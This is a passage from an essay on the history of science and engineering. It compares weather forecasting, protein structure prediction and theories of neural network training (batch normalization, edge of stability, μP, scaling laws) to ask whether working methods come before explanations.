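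*C*ᴅ = *C*ʟ² / (π*A*),

where *C*ᴅ and *C*ʟ measure drag and lift for a wing of a given area and speed, and *A* is the wing's span divided by its average width. Doubling *A* halves this drag, and the change the Wrights made in 1902 had doubled it from about three to six.

Designers could now calculate how much a longer wing would save, and weigh that against the extra structure it needed. They could also test one wing in a tunnel and work out how a longer one with the same cross-section would behave. Before 1904, mathematicians had good equations for fluids, but when they left out friction to make them solvable, they found that a body moving steadily through air should have no drag. In a paper that year, Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, and that much of the drag arises where this layer breaks away. Neither theory could reliably choose the best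 cross-section for a wing, so engineers went on testing. In 1933 the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics published measurements of 78 related wing sections.

Smeaton, Watt and the Wrights all changed known quantities, measured the results on small models and applied them to full-size machines, so neither steam nor flight advanced by blind trial. Nelson thinks a strong applied science needs these conditions. Watt and the Wrights also began their experiments after a machine had performed worse than it should have, much as scurvy research picked up when lime juice failed.

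### Weather

In weather forecasting, the theory came first. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that forecasters could calculate tomorrow's weather from today's using the laws of motion and heat. Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the air pressure over part of Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but it hardly changed. His equations were sound, but small errors in the starting winds had ruined the forecast. Useful forecasts of this kind required better methods and electronic computers, which produced their first forecasts in 1950.

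Modern numerical forecasting still follows Bjerknes's plan. As ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast. A computer then applies the physical equations to a global grid of points in short time steps. Researchers approximate clouds and other processes too small for the grid, and tune these approximations partly by experience. Because small errors in the starting state grow, forecasters also run the program many times from slightly different starting states. This set of forecasts, called an ensemble, shows which outcomes are likely.

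Learned models replace the equations with a neural network. Engineers at Google DeepMind trained one, GraphCast, on 40 years of past weather, adjusting its 36.7 million weights until it could predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back into the model. A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, and by 2025 the best ones were beating the leading physics-based models on most average measures of accuracy.

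Learned weather models were expected to do poorly on weather that nobody had seen before. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested three of these models on weather that broke local records. For 2020 they had 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. The European Centre's physics model was more accurate than the learned models at nearly every forecast range. The learned models underestimated the heat records, and the error grew with the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

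In October, two teams disputed this. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, point out that the three models give a single forecast and are trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 °C or 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 37 °C. If a researcher later collects only the days that reached 40 °C, this forecast looks 3 degrees too cold every time, even though it is the best by that measure across all days. The physics model's single forecast is one possible course of the weather, so it can reach the extremes. Zhang and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by also examining cases where the forecast broke the record, and the physics model still did better, but this test also compared an average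 with a single possible outcome.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. Their main score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

| Ensemble | Improvement in score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
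| Physics model | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics model with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles were clearly better than the raw physics ensemble, but applying a simple statistical correction to it closed most of the gap in missed records. The result also depends on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of 2022 contain about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appear in both. The learned models had a large lead when checked against one reconstruction and an inconsistent lead against the other. They were ahead again at 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in their ensembles.

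*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with the physics ensemble up to ten days ahead. The learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records at almost every range, but their advantage on wind faded for more extreme records and longer forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that even single forecasts from learned models usually carried more information about extremes once all the forecasts had received the same statistical adjustment. On present evidence, learned models are better at forecasting record heat, and the April result reflects the type of forecast more than the models' ability to handle new conditions. However, Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and did not establish how the models would perform on rare events such as extreme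 rain.

These models still depend heavily on physics. Most start from an estimate of the atmosphere produced by a physics-based system. The past weather in their training data is also a reconstruction, which uses a physics model to fill the gaps between observations. ECMWF is now running a prototype that uses neither. It was trained on observations alone and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them, though so far it uses data from only some of the available instruments.

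Meteorologists can still explain a heatwave by the movement and warming of air, but they can't explain how a machine-learning model predicted it. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) says it remains unclear whether such models learn reusable physical concepts or only scattered statistical associations.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found some evidence of physical concepts in GraphCast. They used a second network to break GraphCast's internal activity into a few thousand recurring patterns, or features. One feature was active where there were tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector it scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best single unit of the original network scored 0.01. When the researchers strengthened or weakened this feature during a forecast, the predicted storm strengthened or weakened too, and the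 changes in wind and pressure were physically consistent. Two other features followed the seasonal spread of sea ice, which GraphCast receives no data on, though this evidence is only correlational. Some features followed GraphCast's own grid and had no evident connection to the weather.

This begins to show which parts of the network matter, but it doesn't yet explain how GraphCast calculates a storm's path. The researchers had an advantage that people studying other networks often lack, because meteorologists already know how cyclones behave and could say which changes would be sensible.

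### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen unfolded an enzyme in a test tube and found that it refolded by itself, so the sequence of amino acids must determine the shape. Biologists then had two problems: predicting the shape from the sequence and explaining how the chain folds into it.

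Cyrus Levinthal showed in 1969 why the protein-folding problem is hard. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying all of them at ten trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they can't find their shapes by random search.

AlphaFold 2, another Google DeepMind system, largely solved the first problem for single chains in 2020. In a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its accuracy was competitive with laboratory measurement. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) say in *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy* that this result reshaped structural biology. AlphaFold works from a protein's sequence and similar sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they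 probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into a shape by training on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

AlphaFold predicts where a protein's atoms end up and estimates how reliable the prediction is. It doesn't model the folding process, so it doesn't show which parts form first, how fast they form or why folding fails. The most common mutation behind cystic fibrosis removes a single amino acid, which causes most copies of the protein to misfold, and the cell then destroys them. A prediction of the final structure doesn't show where folding went wrong. AlphaFold often predicts almost the same shape for a mutant protein that can't hold that shape. As *Quantitative Modelling in Stem Cell Biology and Beyond* notes, a neural network can predict a system very well even though the system is nothing like a neural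 network.

Since the 1990s, however, physicists have explained how a folding protein chain avoids Levinthal's endless search. Many small steps towards the final shape lower the chain's energy, so it can reach that shape from many starting points. Computer simulations have also followed some small, fast-folding proteins atom by atom. This work explains folding in general and in a few proteins, but it couldn't predict protein shapes on anything like AlphaFold's scale.

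The predictions can also help biologists explain how proteins work, even though the prediction method is opaque. Crystallographers showed how aspirin blocks an enzyme by determining the enzyme's structure, and biologists can now begin such work with a predicted structure for almost any protein.

### Whether biology still needs mechanisms

AlphaFold's success led de Lorenzo (2024), in *The principle of uncertainty in biology*, to ask whether machine learning will end mechanistic studies. Molecular biologists had long assumed they had to understand the principles before developing applications. Machine learning lets them go straight to the application, which de Lorenzo calls a partial return to the trial and error of the prescientific era.

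He gives three reasons why living things may be impossible to understand fully. They grow and evolve, so an organism is never quite the same from one measurement to the next. Their parts behave differently in different surroundings. For example, the same stretch of DNA can have different effects in different parts of the genome. And they consist of soft materials that change shape. His hardest case is the gut microbiome, in which many species exchange genes and chemicals with each other and their host. He suggests that biologists may have to give up on mechanism beyond a certain level of complexity, as physicists gave up on exact positions for subatomic particles, and that they should celebrate this.

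The comparison with physics is weak because quantum mechanics sets an exact limit on how definite a particle's position and momentum can both be, while de Lorenzo gives no way to calculate where mechanistic explanation fails in biology. His reasons show that a complete account of an organism would be extremely difficult, but biologists can accept that and still explain particular enzymes and diseases. AlphaFold is also a poor example of something that can't be explained, since physicists have made progress on protein folding.

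A 2022 essay by Markov Bio goes much further, arguing that the aim of biomedicine is to control the body and that human-readable explanations get in the way. It says a doctor with a perfect map of every molecule in a cell still wouldn't know what to do, because nobody could calculate from it how the whole would behave. The essay proposes training one very large network on every kind of biological data to predict what each intervention would do. Its main argument is historical: in language and games, researchers who built human knowledge into their programs eventually lost to those who used general methods with more data and computation.

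The essay also cites disappointing results. Biologists have learned a great deal about mechanisms, yet the number of new drugs per dollar of research halved about every nine years for six or seven decades before levelling off. Regulation became stricter over that time, and chemists may have found the easier drugs first, so the decline doesn't show that focusing on mechanisms is to blame. Imatinib, one of the few clear successes the essay names, was designed to target a known cause of disease. The essay also predicted prematurely that self-driving car companies that divide driving into human-designed steps, such as Waymo, would lose, but by 2025 Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week.

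Data from experiments on people are scarce, which is the most serious obstacle to the plan and one that Markov Bio itself discusses at length. Researchers can't try millions of drugs on patients the way a chess program can play millions of games against itself. They have to experiment on mice and cells, which often respond differently. Records of what happened without an intervention are no substitute. In *On combining machine learning-based and theoretical ecosystem models*, the blogger vboussange wrote the rules for an artificial ecosystem and tested models on it. A learned model forecast the undisturbed ecosystem accurately but failed once something disturbed it. A simplified mechanistic model couldn't forecast accurately even without a disturbance, so knowing roughly how the parts interact was not enough either.

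König, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *AI models and the future of genomic research and medicine*, worry about how biologists will check the predictions of neural networks. Networks can now suggest which of many small genetic differences cause a disease. The usual proof is to introduce the difference into cells or animals relevant to the disease and see what happens, but there are far too many candidates, each with a tiny effect. None of the studies they discuss had completed this test. They think biologists may come to accept predicted causes without it. They also note that randomised trials were black boxes long before machine learning. Unlike a network's prediction about a gene, though, a trial tests an intervention on people.

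Others would rather combine mechanistic models with machine learning. In *Mechanistic models versus machine learning* (2018), Ruth Baker and Antoine Jérusalem argue that the two have complementary strengths, according to a summary by Oxford Mathematics (2018). *The rise of scientific machine learning* explains that mechanistic models give insight but become unmanageable with too many variables, while learned models handle many variables but give little insight.

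In their review, Huang and colleagues describe several ways to combine neural networks with scientific knowledge. Researchers can train a network to imitate a slow simulation and produce results faster. They can penalise a network during training whenever it breaks a known law, which helps when data are scarce. They can also write equations for the part of a system they understand, let a network fill in the rest, and then look for a simple formula that matches what the network learned. The last method is the most interesting here because it uses an opaque model to find a candidate mechanism.

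A hybrid model can succeed even if its mechanistic part contributes nothing, so Huang and colleagues sensibly give most weight to studies that test whether that part adds anything. They also warn that a prediction which agrees with an assumed mechanism doesn't prove that the assumption is right.

### The order of events

Thermodynamics and Prandtl's theory of wings both came after working machines, as in LeCun's order, but with Diesel's engine and numerical forecasting, people had the theory first and spent years making it work. Even for steam engines, the order depends on which explanation is meant, since Torricelli's work on air pressure came before Newcomen's engine, Watt's account of wasted heat came after it, and the molecular theory of heat came later still.

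In weather forecasting and protein prediction, researchers found ways to predict outcomes without relying on an explanation of them. This doesn't refute the inevitability claim, because physicists are still studying folding and may yet explain it protein by protein. But it removes one reason to study folding. Before 2020, a biologist who wanted to know a protein's shape and couldn't crystallise it had a practical interest in how proteins fold. Most biologists in that position can now look up a prediction, so those still studying folding need another reason, such as curiosity or a disease in which proteins misfold.

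## Mathematical and experimental explanations of how neural networks train

The engineers who trained GraphCast and AlphaFold used methods that earlier researchers had found largely by trial and error. These methods should be easier to explain than protein folding or the effects of lithium, because people wrote the training program and can record everything it does. So far researchers have explained a few of them well, but the best-known explanation of a very popular method turned out to be wrong.

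### Batch normalization

Each layer of a neural network passes numbers called activations to the next. Training programs usually work through the data in small random groups called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each activation during training by subtracting its average over the mini-batch and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a mini-batch of four images, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the rescaled values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Values of 20, 40, 60 and 80 would give the same result. The network then multiplies the rescaled values by one learned number and adds another, so training can give them a different scale if that reduces the error.

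Ioffe and Szegedy, who both worked at Google, tried this on one of the best image classifiers of the time.

| Version of the network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the step size and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the step size and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

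The paper is famous for cutting the number of training steps 14-fold, but that figure also reflects several other changes, such as removing a technique called dropout. Batch normalization alone cut the number of steps by a little more than half. It also made larger step sizes possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy multiplied the original network's step size by five, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

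Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. Each training step changes all the layers at once, so every layer has to learn from inputs whose typical size and spread keep changing. They expected that fixing the average and spread would give each layer steadier inputs. In a small network that read handwritten digits, activations (the values passed between layers) drifted less with batch normalization, and the network learned faster. This showed that steadier activations and faster learning occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Cardiologists had similar evidence linking premature heartbeats to sudden death before CAST.

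Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalization helps training by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They trained a network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and added random noise to the activations after normalizing them. The average and spread of the noise changed at every step, so each layer's inputs were less steady than in a plain network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than the plain one. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

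They also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changed when the program updated the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. One 25-layer network had almost no shift throughout training without batch normalization. With it, the network trained far better, even though a layer's gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated.

These are the controlled experiments that Rahimi and Recht had called for, and the paper acknowledges comments from both. The noise experiment is especially convincing because it removed the supposed cause and the benefit remained.

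Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is like the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent computes the slope at the current location and takes a step downhill. On rough ground the slope can change completely within one step, so a long step may end somewhere higher. With batch normalization, the slope changed far less over the length of a step, by a factor of almost 100 early in training, which would make longer steps safe. They also proved that adding a single normalization layer smooths the loss under fairly mild conditions.

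The evidence that a smoother loss explains the faster training is weaker than the evidence against covariate shift as the explanation. Several other ways of rescaling activations also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though they left the activations less steady than in a network without rescaling. But because all of these methods rescale activations, comparing them can't separate the effect of smoothness from other effects of rescaling.

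*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) argues that batch normalization speeds up training because it separates the length of a unit's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each independently. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), a thesis, describes work on residual networks, in which signals can skip layers. Batch normalization makes these networks behave at first as if they had fewer layers, which makes them easier to train.

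*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists smoothing, speed and stability as benefits of normalization and adds a less obvious effect. Doubling all the weights that feed a normalized unit doubles its activations, and the normalization then cancels the change. The loss stays the same, but the gradient halves. Each step is then half as long, and because the weights are twice as large, it changes their direction only a quarter as much. Engineers had long used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, to keep networks from fitting their training data too closely. With batch normalization, its main effect is instead to keep the weights small so that the steps remain effective.

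These explanations are compatible and each may be partly right, but nobody has established how much each contributes. Most of them concern how fast a network trains, not how well it does on new examples. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that normalization helps with new examples by limiting the network's capacity, the range of functions it can fit.

Some recent textbooks still give the original explanation of batch normalization, despite the experiment that undercut it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without batch normalization, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Machine Learning* (2025) also presents batch normalization as a remedy for internal covariate shift, though it says only that the shift "may" do harm.

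Some recent networks train without normalization. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalization layer in transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the function γ·tanh(α*x*) + β. This function squashes extreme values into a fixed range, one number at a time, without computing an average or a spread. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that the tanh function performs as well as normalization, and that another S-shaped function performs better than both. These comparisons involve close relatives of batch normalization that rescale within each example, but they make it unlikely that averages and spreads are essential. The better function came from a large search through candidates. It seems to do better because it handles new examples better, which an account of smoother training doesn't address.

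Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was probably wrong, but it led them to batch normalization, which engineers have used ever since. Similarly, a mistaken idea about uric acid led John Cade to lithium as a treatment for mania.

### Steps that should be too large

Training a neural network requires choosing a step size, also called the learning rate, and engineers mostly choose it by trying several values. Steps that are too small waste time. Mathematicians have long known exactly when a step is too large, at least on a simple curve.

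Suppose that a network has a single weight *x* and that the loss is ½*ax*², a U-shaped valley with its lowest point at zero. The number *a* is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The slope at *x* is *ax*, and gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size η:

new *x* = *x* − η*ax* = (1 − η*a*)*x*.

Each step therefore multiplies *x* by 1 − η*a*. The weight approaches zero only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature *a* to be less than 2/η. If the curvature is greater, every step jumps across the valley and lands higher up the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. A step size of 0.09 multiplies *x* by −0.8 each time, and a step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2.

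| Steps taken | *x* with step size 0.09 (limit on curvature 22.2) | *x* with step size 0.11 (limit on curvature 18.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38.34 |

The loss of a real network curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable at a given learning rate η. The traditional theory therefore suggests that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

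Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness kept rising during training until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, the swings grew, and the loss went up. According to the formula, the swings should have kept growing. Instead, the sharpness settled at or just above 2/η, and the loss began to fall again, unevenly. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it in many network designs, including a transformer. In one run they reduced the step size partway through, which raised the limit on sharpness from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started climbing again and stopped at the new limit.

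Engineers who picked step sizes by trial were right to ignore the theory, because avoiding the edge with smaller steps would have made training much slower. In a standard image network called VGG, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the researchers approximated training with infinitely small steps. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps, about 50 times fewer.

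The sharpness of this VGG network rose about 350-fold even though the network used batch normalization, so whatever smoothing batch normalization provides doesn't keep sharpness low. Cohen and colleagues argue that their result can be reconciled with Santurkar and colleagues' result.

Cohen and colleagues saw the pattern so clearly because they calculated the slope from all the training data at every step. This is called full-batch training, and engineers almost never use it because it is so slow. In ordinary training, each mini-batch gives a slightly different slope. Earlier researchers who worked with mini-batches had suspected something similar but couldn't confirm it because of this noise.

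In 2021 researchers couldn't explain why the weights didn't diverge. Alex Damian and co-workers found that this is mainly because the swings themselves reduce the sharpness. The loss ½*yx*², which has two weights, shows how. Here *y* is the curvature of the valley that *x* swings across. The slope in the *y* direction is ½*x*², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so every swing pushes *y* down. With a step size of 0.1, the swings grow as long as *y* is above 20. If *x* starts at 1 and *y* at 21, the swings grow to about 1.8 over ten steps, by which time *y* has fallen to 19.9 and the swings begin to shrink. In a real network, further training pushes the sharpness back up and the cycle repeats.

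Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this into a theory of whole training runs. Following every swing is hopeless, especially when the weights swing in several directions at once, so they worked out the average path. The swings to either side cancel, but their effect on the sharpness doesn't. When there is one unstable direction, the average path moves in the direction

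−[∇*L* + ½σ²∇*S*],

where *L* is the loss, *S* is the sharpness, ∇ stands for the direction and steepness of the fastest increase, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. In other words, large steps make gradient descent behave as though it were reducing the loss and a penalty on curvature at the same time. The researchers didn't choose σ² to fit the data. Only one value holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and when they calculated that value, it matched the swings they measured.

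The equation closely tracked the weights and the loss over long training runs in several kinds of network. A similar equation worked for RMSProp, a method that automatically adjusts the step size for each weight. This account comes close to the strict definition of mechanistic understanding because it explains what keeps training stable and how, and makes numerical predictions that could easily have been wrong.

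The theory covers only full-batch training, and its derivation is informal. With mini-batches, larger steps still lead to flatter regions, but the sharpness doesn't settle at a value anyone can calculate beforehand. The theory also doesn't explain why the sharpness keeps rising. So engineers can't yet use it to choose a step size for an ordinary training run.

Practitioners have a rule of thumb that if they double both the mini-batch size and the step size and take half as many steps, the network follows nearly the same path. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, theorists later derived this rule by treating the randomness of mini-batches like the random jostling of particles in physics. They also worked out that for methods like RMSProp, the step size should grow only with the square root of the mini-batch size.

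### Settings that carry over from small networks

Training a large network many times with different settings is too expensive, so engineers would like to choose the settings on a small one. This fails with the usual way of setting up a network, because the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu published the maximal update parameterization, or μP, a set of rules for rescaling the settings according to width so that the best values before rescaling stay roughly the same.

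A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If each input is about size 1, the total is only about √*n* times the size of one weight. Weights of about size 1/√*n* therefore give a total of about size 1, however large *n* is.

Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes don't cancel. Many engineers use the Adam method, which moves each weight by roughly the step size η however steep the slope is. If a unit has *n* incoming weights and all *n* changes push its total in the same direction, a single step shifts the total by about *n* × η. In a layer 256 units wide, a step size of 0.004 shifts the total by about 1, which is substantial but manageable. In a layer 4,096 units wide, the same step size would shift it by about 16 and overwhelm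 what the unit had been computing. To keep the shift at about 1, the engineer has to divide the step size by 16, to 0.00025. In general, the step size for such a layer should be proportional to 1/*n*. An engineer can find the constant of proportionality by trial on a narrow network, then calculate the step size for wider ones.

The rules for other layers come from analyzing training as the width grows without limit. Yang and Hu found that, in this limit, training that neither stalls nor explodes must be either "lazy" or "rich". In lazy training, the weights barely move, and the network gets its answers by combining the random features it started with. In rich training, the internal features change to suit the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate one with only three. When its output was multiplied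 by 30, the larger network reduced its error while its weights hardly moved. When the multiplier was 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so μP sets the scale of the output to keep training rich.

When Yang and co-workers tested the rules on transformers of different widths, the best step size stayed almost constant, whereas under the usual setup it changed with width. Theory led to a practical method here, as it did for Rudolf Diesel. But the theory concerns infinitely wide networks, and it doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at the widths people use. Researchers are now studying how quickly the best settings stabilise as width increases.

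### Scaling laws

The scaling law that relates a language model's loss to its size is useful but still has no agreed explanation. Jared Kaplan and co-workers at OpenAI measured it in 2020. With enough data and computation, the loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of weights. Ten times as many weights therefore reduce the loss by about 16%, and halving it would take roughly 9,000 times as many.

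Companies used these curves to plan very expensive training runs, but the first curves misled them. Kaplan's team had concluded that most of a larger budget should go into a larger network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and co-workers at DeepMind found that the network and its training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on much more text, beat an earlier one with 280 billion weights that used about the same amount of computation. Both teams had fitted curves to experiments, and an engineer in 2020 had no theory for deciding which fit to trust. Researchers found the mistake only by running more experiments.

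One of several explanations of the laws is based on how many independent ways the data can vary. A network learns something like a map of its data, and more weights allow it to place reference points closer together. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes four times as many points if the data vary in two ways, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many if they vary in ten. The error then falls as a power of the number of weights, and it falls more slowly when the data vary in more ways.

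Another explanation, by Eric Michaud and co-workers, is that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose that lacking the *k*th skill adds 1/*k*² to the error. The remaining error is then about 0.095 after the network has learned the first ten skills and about 0.010 after the first hundred. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the error to about a tenth, which is a power law. On this account, the smooth curve is made up of many small jumps. A third proposal is that networks pack more features into a layer than it has units, so the features interfere with one another, and the interference falls as the layer widens.

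All three explanations produce a curve of the right shape, so the shape can't show which is correct. Anaesthetists had the same problem with the olive-oil rule, which fitted both the membrane theory and the protein theory. A better test is to predict the exponent, such as Kaplan's 0.076, from measurements of the data before training any network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says that nobody can yet do this reliably for realistic networks, though some work from 2026 has made progress towards it. The exponent may also depend on the network's design and the training method, so a theory of the data alone might not be enough to predict it.

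### The case for learning mechanics

The paper that makes this admission also makes the most confident case for a theory. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors, including Jeremy Cohen, who worked on the edge-of-stability experiments, published it in April 2026. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. It would predict the broad course of training from the network's design, data and training method, and would describe averages over many weights, the way thermodynamics describes a gas.

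They concede that engineers still train networks by methods found "largely through trial and error", and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They also suggest that the mysteries are deeper than they were one or two decades ago. But they offer five lines of evidence on the other side.

| Line of evidence | Example | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly | Networks with only linear layers learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solvable model of deep networks that learn complicated functions |
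| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely wide networks are either lazy or rich | Agreement on which limit of infinite depth matters |
| Simple laws about overall quantities | Scaling laws; sharpness settling at 2/η | A derivation of the exponents; a reason why sharpness rises |
| Settings that theorists can treat separately | μP; the curvature penalty from large steps | An equally good account of mini-batch training |
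| Behaviour that many different networks share | Two image generators with different designs make nearly identical pictures from the same random noise | An agreed way to measure how similar two networks are inside |

There is good evidence that parts of training follow discoverable laws. It is weaker evidence that researchers will discover more of them, because Simon and his co-authors chose their examples from their own field's successes. The paper mentions normalization layers, which have no agreed explanation, mainly among the things that better solvable models might one day help explain.

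Simon and his co-authors also answer several objections. One is that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning succeeded only recently, that many more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. The first two points are fair, but the third would be equally true if the field were never going to succeed.

Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with large language models. The reply is that theories of small pieces can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole, and μP supports this. A third objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to help with that. In response, the paper compares learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour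 to psychology. Biologists still need their own experiments even when the physics is settled, so the comparison also implies that a complete learning mechanics would leave much to other fields. It might predict how fast a network improves at arithmetic without showing how the network adds, although researchers have worked out how some small networks do modular addition.

### Nothing hidden, and still hard

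The paper's strongest argument for optimism is that nothing about training is hidden. Engineers write down the network's design, the data, the task and the rule for updating the weights. They can record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, and change one thing at a time. If they also fix the random choices and the order of the computer's arithmetic, they can repeat a run exactly, whereas a pharmacologist can't give a patient the same drug twice from the same starting point.

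*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a blog post by a researcher in the area, points out that physicists usually discover special cases first and the fundamental law much later. But people who study neural networks have known the fundamental law from the start, because it is the update rule written into the program.

LeCun's comparison with fluids fits neural networks well, because knowing the training rule is not enough to understand its complicated consequences. Each weight's change depends on the values of the others, so millions or billions of weights change together, and small changes in the settings can alter the result. The data are even harder to deal with, because a researcher can look at every photograph in a training set and still be unable to say in mathematical terms what photographs have in common.

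Neural networks are an unusually good test of the conditional claim because they meet nearly all of Nelson's conditions for a strong applied science, and the instruments for studying them are close to perfect. The step-size problem fits the claim, since researchers had a numerical account of full-batch training about three years after Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability. Batch normalization doesn't fit, because eleven years after Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, researchers with the same instruments and experiments that are just as easy to run have ruled out the first explanation but haven't agreed on another. Good experiments and the ability to see a system's parts help a great deal, but they evidently don't guarantee an explanation within a decade.

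### What critics dispute

*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post about the case for learning mechanics, finds it more convincing that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer complains that theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. μP is the main exception, but the reviewer thinks engineers could have found its rules by experiment or with a much simpler calculation. The reviewer also reports that engineers who work on large language models say such theories haven't helped them in practice. This evidence is second-hand and the number of engineers isn't given, but it is consistent with the paper's own admission about daily practice.

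The complaint that these theories only explain known facts is a little too harsh. The theory of the average path predicted the size of the swings and the course of whole training runs, which nobody could have worked out from the earlier experiments. But the complaint is fair for the explanations of scaling laws, which reproduce an already known curve.

The reviewer's other main point is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned. Even if it succeeds completely, it will be a theory of only some aspects of deep learning, which is less than the paper's title implies. Simon and his co-authors would probably agree that the theory is partial, since they say that describing everything should not be its goal.

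Sophisticated theories of training have done poorly at explaining language models, so a commenter on the review suggests that the explanation may lie in the data instead. A well-known experiment from 2016 supports this. Researchers gave a network images with random labels, and the usual training method fitted them perfectly. Such a network can't label new images correctly, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. The same kind of network, trained the same way, does well on new images when the labels are real, so the network and the training method can't be the whole explanation. The reviewer agrees that the data matter but replies that the training method must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and his co-authors also want a theory of both. Nobody in the exchange offers a theory of data, and *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports finding no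 satisfying one either.

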